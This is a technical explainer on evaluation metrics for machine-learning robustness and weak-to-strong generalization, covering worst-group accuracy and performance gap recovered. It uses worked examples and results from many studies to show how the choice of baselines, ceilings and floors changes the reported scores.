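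Conflict accuracy and worst-group accuracy also differ for a model that overcorrects. A student that always gave the opposite of the cue's answer would have a conflict accuracy of 100% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it would get every example in the agreement set wrong. After ordinary training, the worst groups are typically those where the cue is misleading. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives, for a simple mathematical model, that the worst groups are instead those where the cue is right if the classifier uses the cue in reverse. In experiments on pictures of cats and dogs, *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) found that moderate suppression of a cue improved accuracy, while very strong suppression made a different group the worst and eventually ruined the model.

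Worst-group accuracy can be low because the model favours one label, not only because it relies on the cue. Averaged over the two backgrounds, CLIP with ViT-B/32 gets 77% of waterbirds and 62% of landbirds right, while the other encoder gets 68% and 80%. This helps explain why the worst group is landbirds on water for ViT-B/32 and waterbirds on land for the other encoder. Comparing the same type of bird on different backgrounds shows the cue's effect more clearly. A mismatched background lowers ViT-B/32's accuracy by 54 points on landbirds and 35 on waterbirds, and the other encoder's by 32 and 35.

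A group can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the cue. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) tried to measure how much of a dataset's difficulty comes from its cue. They trained one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, to discourage reliance on the cue. They then took the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct labels in the worst group, which is positive if the reweighted model does better. It was 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.15 for MultiNLI, even though accuracy varied almost as much between groups on MultiNLI as on Waterbirds after normal training. The negation words that serve as MultiNLI's cue therefore don't seem to be the main reason its worst group is hard.

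That conclusion depends on whether reweighting effectively discourages use of the cue. When Sagawa and colleagues gave small groups more weight on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell from 66.4% to 64.8%, but group DRO raised it to 77.7%. The negative value could therefore mean that reweighting failed. However, Bell and colleagues got almost identical results when they used group DRO for their comparison, so the role of the cue in MultiNLI is still unsettled after these two papers.

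In the Waterbirds dataset, the effect of a misleading background is hard to separate from the effect of having few training examples, because the two groups with misleading backgrounds are also the two smallest in training. Waterbirds are also the rarer class, at 23% of the training images. In one of the group DRO models, accuracy fell between training and test by 15.4 points for the smallest group but only 1.0 point for the largest. Some of the failures on rare groups may therefore come from having few training examples.

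Wrong labels can also lower worst-group accuracy. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes a list of bird species that marks the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as water birds. All three live on land, and the list marks another towhee as a land bird. A likely cause is a text search for "tern", a kind of seabird, that also matched "Eastern" and "Western". If Waterbirds contained the same three errors, they would affect about 43 of the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, assuming its 200 species are about equally common. A model that recognised every bird correctly would then score about 93% on that group.

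### Comparisons with other measures

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 training methods and 12 datasets, and compared worst-group accuracy with other measures. Worst-group accuracy rose with accuracy on equally sized groups, as one would expect, but tended to fall as worst-case precision rose. *Precision* is the share of items given a label that actually have that label.

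Changing the threshold can produce this trade-off. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model flags 60 of them along with 20 healthy people. It correctly classifies 60% of the ill patients and 98% of the healthy ones, and 75% of the people it flags are ill. With a lower threshold, it might flag 90 ill patients and 180 healthy people. Worst-group accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but only a third of the people it flags are ill. Yang and colleagues consider this especially worrying for medical diagnosis.

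A method's worst-group accuracy on one dataset also poorly predicts its worst-group accuracy on another. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, were only mildly correlated. A method's score therefore depends partly on the kind of bias and the difficulty of the task.

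Some researchers combine the minimum with the average. *SAGE* (2025) reports the harmonic mean of the two, which is twice their product divided by their sum. One CLIP result on Waterbirds has an average accuracy of 92.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 48.4%, so its harmonic mean is 63.6%. In the running example, Student A would score 0%, B 84% and C 65%. The harmonic mean stays low when either number is low, but the problem of how to weight the average remains.

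### Whether gains reflect less use of the cue

Removing the cue directly tends to raise worst-group accuracy. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) breaks down CLIP's representation of an image into concepts and deletes those associated with the background. On Waterbirds, this improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6% and reduced the gap between worst-group and average accuracy by 17.8%. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise coloured digits and varied how well colour predicted the digit. As colour became more predictive, the networks' representations carried more information about colour, and worst-group accuracy fell.

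However, a rise in worst-group accuracy does not show that the model's representation has lost the cue, because the model may just be using its existing features differently. Yang and colleagues divided networks into a feature extractor and a final classifier. On datasets with misleading cues, training the classifier on balanced data substantially raised worst-group accuracy, while balancing the feature extractor's training made little difference.

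*BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested what happens when a model trained with group DRO learns from biased data again. The researchers used CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue, because blond men are rare in the dataset. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. When they froze its features and trained a new final layer on the original biased data, worst-group accuracy dropped to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they got with features from ordinary training. A separate classifier could also identify gender from the group DRO features with 92.5% accuracy.

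Deng and colleagues then added a training penalty that brought the average features of men and women with the same hair colour closer together. This raised worst-group accuracy only from 86.3% to 88.0% with the original final layer, but from 40.7% to 64.1% with the new one. Models with similar worst-group accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how easily further training brings the bias back. Deng and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that the original group DRO classifier based its answers on gender, because its final layer may have made little use of the gender information in its features.

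Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, give another reason to distinguish a model's output from its internal processing. At each layer, they replaced an image's internal values at the cue's location with those from a version of the image without the cue. This reversed most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, and by then the cue's traces had spread beyond that location. Wang and Lu conclude that a correction at a fixed late layer may change the answer without removing the model's dependence on the cue.

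Training sets with no exceptions to the cue are a harder test, because a method can't improve by giving the exceptions more weight. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell from 64.9% on the usual Waterbirds to 46.4% when every training image had a matching background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains CLIP to form representations that don't change with the background, and the model's worst-group accuracy was almost the same on both versions. Similar accuracy on both versions is better evidence of reduced cue use than a high score on the usual version alone.

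A more direct test is to change only the cue and see whether the model's answer changes. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of examples, such as the same digit in two colours, and calculates the share of pairs for which the model gives different answers. Misclassifying a difficult bird the same way on both backgrounds lowers a model's worst-group accuracy but does not raise this share. When such pairs are hard to make, examples without the cue can serve as a comparison group. *UNMASK* (2026) tests whether a text classifier gives the label associated with a cue more often for texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label than for texts without the cue.

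Accuracy and cue use also need to be measured separately in recent language models. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) tested Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen models on patient data in which some fields were linked to group membership. Two conditions had similar error rates, 27.3% and 25.8%, but measured reliance on the linked field was +10.1 points in one and −8.1 in the other. These are overall error rates, so they don't show whether worst-group accuracy differed between the conditions.

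### Unknown and ignored groups

To measure worst-group accuracy, the experimenter must know the cue and label every test example with it. Training can work with less exact labels. Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO on CelebA without gender labels, using "wearing lipstick" as a substitute along with four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. The model still reached 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when they used gender and 37.8% for ordinary training. They could measure this only because they had gender labels for the test set. Many researchers also use group labels to choose between models, which gives those models a further advantage.

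The minimum also reflects only one group. A model that scores 60% on all four groups has the same worst-group accuracy as a model that scores 60% on one and 99% on the others. Improving accuracy on any group except the worst leaves the score unchanged, however many examples that group contains. Adding groups makes a failure less likely to go unnoticed, but leaves fewer test examples in each group. This makes the accuracies noisier, and the lowest of several noisy accuracies tends to underestimate the true minimum.

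Worst-group accuracy may not reveal a model's reliance on a cue that nobody considered when defining the groups. Deng and colleagues added a watermark to half of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained two classifiers, one with their penalty and one without. Both scored 76.0% on ordinary test images. On test images designed to reveal reliance on the watermark, the classifier trained with the penalty scored 75.6% and the other scored 52.6%.

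## Performance gap recovered

Conflict accuracy and worst-group accuracy both require the experimenter to know the cue. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR) does not, which makes it the usual measure when the supervisor is a weak model whose errors follow no known rule. It needs only three scores on the same test set:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The supervisor's score is the floor. Performance gap recovered is the student's score minus the floor, divided by the ceiling minus the floor.

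A PGR of 0 means that the student is exactly as accurate as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it is as accurate as it would have been if trained on true labels. The PGR is negative if the student is less accurate than its supervisor, and above 1 if it is more accurate than the model trained on true labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0, but so does one that makes just as many errors on different items.

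In the running example, the supervisor's accuracy is 75% and the ceiling is 95%, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

Student A: (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.20 = 0.75

Student B: (0.88 − 0.75) / 0.20 = 0.65

Student C: (0.91 − 0.75) / 0.20 = 0.80

Student A recovers three quarters of the gap but gets no conflict items right. It still scores higher than Student B, which matches the ceiling model on those items.

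### How copying the bias can close most of the gap

Counting each model's correct answers on the agreement set and the conflict set separately shows where these scores come from. The supervisor correctly answers 750 agreement items and no conflict items.

| Model | Gain over supervisor, agreement set | Gain over supervisor, conflict set | Total gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 150 | 0 | 150 | 0.75 |
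| Student B | 50 | 80 | 130 | 0.65 |
| Student C | 110 | 50 | 160 | 0.80 |
| Ceiling | 120 | 80 | 200 | 1.00 |

All of Student A's gain comes from the 150 agreement items where the supervisor made a random error. PGR counts removing this noise as recovery.

The size of the effect depends on how noisy the labels are. The ceiling model is 5 points more accurate than the cue rule (95% against 90%), and the rule is 15 points more accurate than the noisy supervisor (90% against 75%). A student that copies the rule without the noise closes only the 15 points, so

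PGR of a noiseless copy of the rule = 15 / (15 + 5) = 0.75

If the supervisor had made random errors on 5% of the test items instead of 15%, the same student, giving the same answers, would have a PGR of 5 / (5 + 5) = 0.5. If the supervisor had made no random errors, the student's PGR would be 0.

In this example, a PGR above 0.75 does rule out pure copying, because no student can gain more than 150 items on the agreement set and any further gain must come from correct answers on conflict items. Student C's PGR of 0.80 means it answered at least 10 conflict items correctly, and it actually answered 50. However, calculating this threshold requires knowing how much of the supervisor's error is random, which is usually unknown for a weak model.

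When the conflict set is known, a better solution is to calculate PGR on that set alone. The floor is then 0% and the ceiling 80%, which gives 0 for Student A, 1 for Student B and 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 for Student C. On the agreement set, the scores are 1.25, 0.42 and 0.92. Overall PGR is a weighted average of the two:

PGR = 0.6 × agreement-set PGR + 0.4 × conflict-set PGR

Each set's weight is its share of the gap, 120 / 200 and 80 / 200. Conflict items therefore count for 40% of the score even though they make up 10% of the test set, because the supervisor gets all of them wrong. If the supervisor made 50 random errors instead of 150, the weight of the conflict items would rise to 80%.

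### Results on language tasks, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues introduced PGR in 2023 and calculated it for many pairs of models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. They calculated PGR on 22 language datasets and on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move. They also trained reward models to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred, using data collected for ChatGPT.

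Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, the largest students often recovered more than 50%, and PGR rose with the size of both models. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% for some pairs of similar size. Larger chess students recovered less of the gap. Reward models usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%.

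The largest improvement came from the confidence loss. In this method, the training target is a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's rounded answer

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own rounded answer, rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives a statement a 30% probability of being true and the student's rounded answer is 1, the target at the final α is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, training on these targets raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

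Burns and colleagues also raised PGR on chess by training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last and each labelling data for the next. This helped the largest students most, but it made little difference on language tasks and none for reward models. For reward models, they first trained the models to predict the text of the conversations, without showing them which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training.

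Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their set-up may make methods look better than they would with human supervisors. First, future models may copy people more easily than today's models copy weaker ones. PGR was near zero when every prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, which suggests how much this could matter. Second, pretraining data may already contain the answers, for example in online discussions of simple science questions. Labels would then only have to bring out knowledge that people had written down, whereas a model more capable than people may know things nobody has written down.

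"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested the concern about pretraining data with DINO image models, which were pretrained on unlabelled images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older classifier that scored 56.6% on ImageNet. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. A student can therefore improve on its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining, at least when recognising objects. The experiment leaves open the concern about imitation, because nothing in DINO's pretraining taught it to predict AlexNet's mistakes.

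### Later tests

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It calculated PGR from AUROC instead of accuracy. A badly placed cut-off can lower accuracy but not AUROC, so the two versions of PGR are not directly comparable. On four of the 25 datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling model all had an AUROC above 0.999, which left no meaningful gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21.

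The confidence loss had a less certain effect in this replication. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which would happen only about 1% of the time if each method were equally likely to win. But tests that also accounted for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so its shortfalls on the other five datasets were probably larger than its typical gain. EleutherAI points out that the original experiments also showed little benefit for models of roughly this size.

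EleutherAI's other attempts to raise PGR mostly failed. Relabelling the training data with the student's answers and training a fresh copy on the result brought no consistent improvement over two rounds. EleutherAI also found no consistent improvement from removing the examples where a simple classifier, trained on the student's activations, most strongly contradicted the supervisor's labels. It suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks, but cautions that larger models may behave differently.

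Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that whether the confidence loss helps can depend on the supervisor, even with the same student and task. They trained Qwen-14B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The confidence loss lowered PGR from 4% to −11% when GPT-2 was the supervisor, but raised it from 18% to 33% when the supervisor was the more accurate Qwen-1.8B. A plausible explanation is that greater confidence in its own answers helps a student only if it gets most of the task right early in training.

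PGR is often negative when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) trained supervisors on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had them label images from ImageNet-C, which contains the same kinds of photographs with 19 types of corruption, such as blur and noise. It trained and tested the students on the corrupted images. PGR was negative for 11 of the 19 types, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor, although it was positive when all the images were ordinary. PGR alone cannot show whether the students that did worse had learned a systematic error in the labels or had learned poorly because the labels were very inaccurate.

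Jeon and colleagues also found that supervisors trained in the same way differed much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. To address this, they use several supervisors. The student starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. In most cases, it gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without using any true labels.

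PGR has come close to 1 on familiar data in at least one setting. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes work on a chat dataset with the same pair of Qwen models Wen and colleagues used. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days by refining earlier methods, and agents based on Claude reached 0.97 after five more days.

### What students inherit from supervisors

PGR measures only the net effect of what a student learns from its supervisor. Goel and colleagues separated the components by dividing test items according to whether the supervisor and the ceiling model got them right. Students were correct on 71.9% of the items that only the supervisor got wrong, so they avoided most of the errors that a model of their ability could avoid. They were also correct on 42.2% of the items that only the supervisor got right, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge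 passed on by the supervisor that the ceiling model lacked. Some of these correct answers may be luck, because the items were two-way choices and a second model trained on true labels would also get some of the first one's mistakes right.

Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels can also make the correct answers easier to read from a student's activations, even if the student's own answers improve less. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on weak labels, then trained a linear probe on their activations using true labels. The probe was 78% accurate on average, compared with 72% for a probe on the original model and 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels.

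Equally accurate supervisors can produce students of different quality, as in the two worlds Li and Cai constructed. They also proved that, for linear students and squared error, the student's error can be anywhere from *A* to *A* + *E* under mild conditions, where *A* is the error the student would have after training on true labels and *E* is the supervisor's average squared error. The error is *A* if the student filters out all the supervisor's errors and *A* + *E* if the student inherits all of them. With *A* = 1 and *E* = 5, PGR can be anywhere from −0.25 to 1.

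The proof shows only what can happen. In simulations, Li and Cai measured the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to value in the second case, but still of some use. All their experiments used synthetic data, so it remains open whether accuracy and value diverge as much in practice.

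The evidence from real models is mixed. Jeon and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their students'. But many of their supervisors differed only in their random starting values, so they probably made similar errors. Burns and colleagues' experiments with equally accurate labels point the other way. Accuracy may therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing between similar supervisors but a poor one for comparing different kinds.

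In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report a case in which the supervisors' accuracy hardly affected the students' scores. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using answers from three supervisors that scored 4%, 11% and 19% on the AIME, a difficult American school competition. They did not try to select the better labels, and the students scored 26.0%, 27.2% and 26.8% on the same competition. Qwen3-8B scored 18.9% before this training and 27% to 29% after training on true answers. The supervisors' AIME scores may understate how accurate their labels were, because the training problems came from a different collection.

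Goel and colleagues also found that the similarity of the two models' errors before training had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's improvement. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between the two models. After controlling for those differences, the correlation was −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation.

What a student inherits also depends on the examples the supervisor labels. In the mathematical model of Liu and colleagues, supervisor and student can both represent the task, but the supervisor has learned from limited, noisy data in which exceptions to a cue are rare. In the simplest case, the student's representation of the cue has nothing in common with the supervisor's. Given plenty of examples for the student, the errors due to the cue are then proportional to

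supervisor: (*t* − *s*)²

student: (*u* − *s*)²

where *s* is the share of exceptions in the supervisor's training data, *u* their share in the data it labels for the student, and *t* their share in the test data. The student's error doesn't depend on *t* because it cannot use the supervisor's version of the cue. It learns the supervisor's average behaviour on the data it sees, and a fitted model is most reliable near the average of the data it was fitted to.

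Suppose exceptions make up 5% of the supervisor's training data and 50% of the test data. The supervisor's error due to the cue is then proportional to 0.45², or about 0.20. The student inherits none of this error if 5% of its own examples are exceptions, and all of it if half are. Balancing the student's data therefore removes its advantage, even though this seems an obvious way to reduce reliance on a cue.

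Liu and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on four image datasets. When the supervisor was trained on biased data, the average gain was positive if the student's images had the same mix, and it fell as the mix became more balanced. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, the gain rose as the student's images became more balanced. A second round of training on the examples the student was most confident about helped in both cases, and on Waterbirds it improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 21% relative to the first round.

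### Comparing tasks with different score ranges

For a single task with a fixed supervisor and ceiling, PGR ranks methods exactly as accuracy does, because it subtracts the supervisor's accuracy from every student's accuracy and divides by the same gap between supervisor and ceiling. PGR is useful when that gap differs between the results being compared.

Lang and colleagues provide a clear example with SciQ, a set of science questions, on which their ceiling model scored 93.4%.

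| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 13.2 points | 28.7 points | 46% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 4.3 points | 9.6 points | 45% |

The gain is three times as large with GPT-2, while the student's final accuracy is 10 points higher with Qwen-1.8B. Measured by PGR, ordinary fine-tuning closed almost the same share of the available gap in both cases. Researchers can also use PGR to summarise a method over many tasks, as Burns and colleagues did by reporting the median PGR across 22 datasets. An average of the raw gains would mostly reflect the tasks with the largest gaps.

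The same calculation works for scores other than accuracy. In the harder test by Mallen and colleagues, the best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap in AUROC, or (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53). When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

These percentages are comparable only if the floor and ceiling are defined the same way in each experiment. Mallen and colleagues use a probe trained on false labels as the floor, not a supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that students trained on carefully selected weak labels recovered between 89% and 114% of the gain from true labels, but their floor is the student's own accuracy before training. A student whose accuracy did not change would score 0 on their measure, but its PGR could be positive if it was already more accurate than its supervisor.

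## How the choice of ceiling and floor changes the score

PGR compares the student's score with a floor and a ceiling, and experimenters have some freedom in how they obtain both. In the running example, suppose the ceiling model had reached only 91%, perhaps because it had fewer true labels to learn from. Its gap above the supervisor would shrink from 20 points to 16, and every student's PGR would rise even though the students' answers stayed the same. Using a different baseline that scored 85% as the floor would instead lower every PGR.

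| | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor 75%, ceiling 95% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Floor 75%, ceiling 91% | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Floor 85%, ceiling 95% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Lowering the ceiling multiplies all three scores by the same factor, 20/16 = 1.25. Raising the floor also changes the ratios between them, so B's PGR drops from 87% of A's to 60%. The students rank in the same order in every row, but each row gives a different impression of how well the training worked. In the second row, Student C has recovered the whole gap, although it still gets half the conflict items wrong.

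A ceiling model can also learn the bias, even from true labels. If exceptions to the cue are rare in the training data, a model can fit most of the true labels by following the cue, as the Waterbirds classifier of Sagawa and colleagues did early in training. Suppose the ceiling model gets 890 of the 900 agreement items right but only 30 of the 100 conflict items. Its accuracy is 92%, and Student B's overall PGR is 13/17, or 0.76, which looks unremarkable. But on the conflict set the floor is 0% and the ceiling is 30%, so B's PGR is 0.80/0.30 = 2.67 and C's is 1.67. Both exceed 1 only because the ceiling model follows the cue more often than either student does.

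### Training the ceiling model

In practice, the ceiling is the score of one model after one training run, and it depends on the amount of data and the method, although Burns and colleagues describe it intuitively as "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the effect of the amount of data on probes. They trained probes on 20 language models to detect false statements and other safety-relevant properties, using between 32 and a million true labels. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted a formula to the AUROC of a probe that reads all of a model's layers to judge whether statements are true:

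1 − AUROC = *E* + (0.5 − *E*) × 3,400 / (3,400 + *D*√*N*)

Here *D* is the number of labels, *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *E* = 0.15 × *N*^(−0.22) is the lowest error a probe on a model of that size can reach. With few labels, the error is close to 0.5, which is chance, and it falls towards *E* as *D* grows. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels for the error to fall halfway from 0.5 to *E*, while the largest, with 72 billion, needed 240.

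For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts a probe AUROC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with 100,000. Suppose an experimenter uses each probe in turn as the ceiling, with a floor of 0.55, to score a student whose AUROC is 0.65. The student's PGR is 0.77 with the 1,000-label ceiling, 0.32 with the 10,000-label ceiling and 0.29 with the 100,000-label ceiling. These values are rough because the formula is typically off by about 0.03.

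Researchers usually train the ceiling model on the same examples as the student, changing only the labels, from the supervisor's to the true ones. The comparison then isolates the effect of the supervisor's errors. But if the dataset is small, a PGR near 1 may only mean that true labels wouldn't have taught the student much either.

The training method can matter as much. When training on true labels, Burns and colleagues averaged 82% with full fine-tuning and 72% with a linear probe. If the supervisor scored 62% and the student 70%, the PGR would be 0.4 with the first average as the ceiling and 0.8 with the second. Which method scores higher can depend on the number of labels. Wu and Wei found that a simple probe on the last token approached its best score with fewer labels than a probe that reads all layers, but the all-layer probe scored higher when labels were plentiful.

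For reasoning tasks, the format of the answers has a large effect. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, trained large language models on smaller models' answers to mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the ceiling was 80.4% when the models wrote out their reasoning and 30.9% when they gave only the answer. The supervisor's accuracy fell even further, from 74.8% to 14.6%, and the student's PGR fell from 7% to −6%. The PGR would be meaningless if the ceiling came from one format and the student's accuracy from the other.

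If an extra training step helps the student, evaluators have to decide whether the ceiling model should get it too. Suppose a round of training on unlabelled text raises Student B from 88% to 91%, and the same round would raise the ceiling model from 95% to 97%. B's PGR rises from 0.65 to 0.80 if the ceiling stays at 95%, but only to 16/22, or 0.73, if the ceiling moves to 97%. When Burns and colleagues gave their reward models extra training, they adjusted the ceiling in this way but left the supervisor unchanged, so the floor did not move.

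### Ceilings when the test data differ from the training data

A student tested on unfamiliar data has two possible ceilings. Both come from training the same model on true labels, either for the student's own training data (the *source*) or for the kind of data used in the test (the *target*).

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, calculated both for reward models. They used six datasets of paired chatbot responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. Three datasets were about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the other two in the same group. They used both ordinary training and a method called ANCHOR, which penalises the student if its internal representations move far from those of the pretrained model.

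The table shows one of their cases, in which a Llama model with one billion parameters supervised one with eight billion. The source was HelpSteer3 and the target was Anthropic Helpful. The PGRs are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy on target | PGR with source ceiling | PGR with target ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.96% | 0 | 0 |
| Student, ordinary training | 54.42% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
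| Student, ANCHOR | 61.15% | 1.02 | 0.42 |
| Source ceiling | 60.98% | 1 | 0.41 |
| Target ceiling | 72.64% | 2.45 | 1 |

The ANCHOR student recovered all of the gap when PGR was calculated with the source ceiling, but less than half of it with the target ceiling. Both figures are correct. With the source ceiling, PGR measures how much the student lost by learning from the supervisor's labels instead of true ones. With the target ceiling, it also includes what the student lost by training on the wrong kind of data.

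Le and colleagues separate the two losses by writing the student's distance from the target ceiling as a sum:

target ceiling − student = (target ceiling − source ceiling) + (source ceiling − student)

For the ordinary student in the table, this gives 18.22 = 11.66 + 6.56 points. Averaged over 24 combinations of model, source and target, the first part was 5.22 points. It doesn't depend on the training method, because it involves only models trained on true labels. The second part averaged 1.15 points for ordinary training, 1.05 with the confidence loss, 0.23 with ANCHOR and 2.83 with SEAM, a method in which the larger model writes reasons to help the supervisor choose its labels. Most of the distance would therefore have remained even with correct labels, and an experimenter who used only the target ceiling might have blamed the supervisor for it.

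The average for ANCHOR is only 0.23 because gains and losses in different cases nearly cancelled out. When calculated from the reported accuracies, the second part ranges from −5.2 to +4.8 points, and the student beat the source ceiling in 11 of the 24 cases. The small average therefore doesn't mean that wrong labels made little difference in each case.

The two ceilings can also be almost identical. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on true labels in the two kinds of prompt for their quirky models. On hard questions, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.867 in Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly, and 0.862 in Bob's, where it follows the false rule. The choice of ceiling therefore hardly affected their average results.

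### Scores above 1

Several published PGRs exceed 100%. Shi and colleagues reported some of the clearest examples. Their supervisor answered each question ten times, and they kept only the questions where enough of the answers matched. They trained a student on these, had it answer the discarded questions, and added its most consistent answers to the training set. They then trained a fresh copy of the student on the combined set. The table shows the best result for each pair of models on each benchmark.

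| Models and benchmark | Supervisor | Ceiling | Gap | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 80.4% | 5.6 points | 81.5% | 120.5% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 33.2% | 9.4 points | 35.2% | 121.3% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 75.7% | 27.3 points | 72.9% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 19.6% | 8.2 points | 21.8% | 126.8% |

Another round of relabelling raised the last figure to 134.2%. The student with the lowest PGR improved the most on its supervisor, by 24.6 points compared with 6.7 to 11.4 for the others. In the three cases above 100%, the student beat the ceiling by only 1.1 to 2.2 points, but PGR exceeded 100% by 20 to 27 percentage points because the gaps between floor and ceiling were small.

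Several things could plausibly explain why these students beat the model trained on true answers. They learned from a selection of questions, which may have helped. They also learned from reasoning written by another language model, which may be easier to imitate than the reference solutions. The supervisors were ready-made chat models, and their earlier training may have taught them things that the ceiling model's data did not contain. Training another ceiling model on true answers to the same selection of questions would show how much of the students' advantage came from the selection.

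Le and colleagues report a far more extreme score on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safer and less safe responses. Their Qwen supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling model 88.05%, a difference of one item in a test set of 1,222. A student trained with the confidence loss scored 89.20%, so its PGR was 1,537.5%.

Their other results show that this ceiling was too low. The same Qwen model scored 95.34% on the PKU-SafeRLHF test when they trained it on true labels from RAIL, another dataset about harmlessness. With that score as the ceiling, the student's PGR would be only 17%. Training on the target data doesn't guarantee the higher ceiling. The student improved by only 1.2 points, whichever ceiling is used.

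Goel and colleagues argue that the usual ceiling is generally too low, because a student can also learn things from its supervisor that the ceiling model hasn't learned. They estimated a second ceiling for the combined knowledge of the supervisor and the usual ceiling model. The student's accuracy was 75.1% before training and rose by 7.4 points. The usual ceiling was 11.2 points above the starting accuracy, and the combined ceiling was 14.1 points above it.

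In the running example, the supervisor gets 750 agreement items right and the ceiling model 870. If the supervisor is right on every agreement item the ceiling model misses, the two together cover all 900. The supervisor is always wrong on the conflict set, so it adds nothing there, and the combined ceiling is 98%. This ceiling is hard to reach because a student would have to know which model is right whenever they disagree. It is better seen as an estimate of the room for improvement than as a score the student should achieve.

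### Floors

The supervisor's score is the natural floor for testing whether a student surpassed its supervisor, but a score measured from that floor does not show whether the training helped. Suppose a model is 80% accurate before training, learns from a supervisor that is 70% accurate, and ends up at 76% with a ceiling of 90%. Its PGR is 6/20, or 0.30, although the training made it 4 points less accurate. Goel and colleagues encountered this problem with three small supervisors, which were less accurate on some tasks than the student was before training. They excluded these supervisors and measured gains from the student's initial accuracy instead of using PGR.

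Their averages for the remaining supervisors, which were 4.1 points more accurate than the untrained student, show how much the baselines matter. The calculated recovery for the same student ranges from a third to two thirds:

| | Usual ceiling | Combined ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor as floor | 0.46 | 0.33 |
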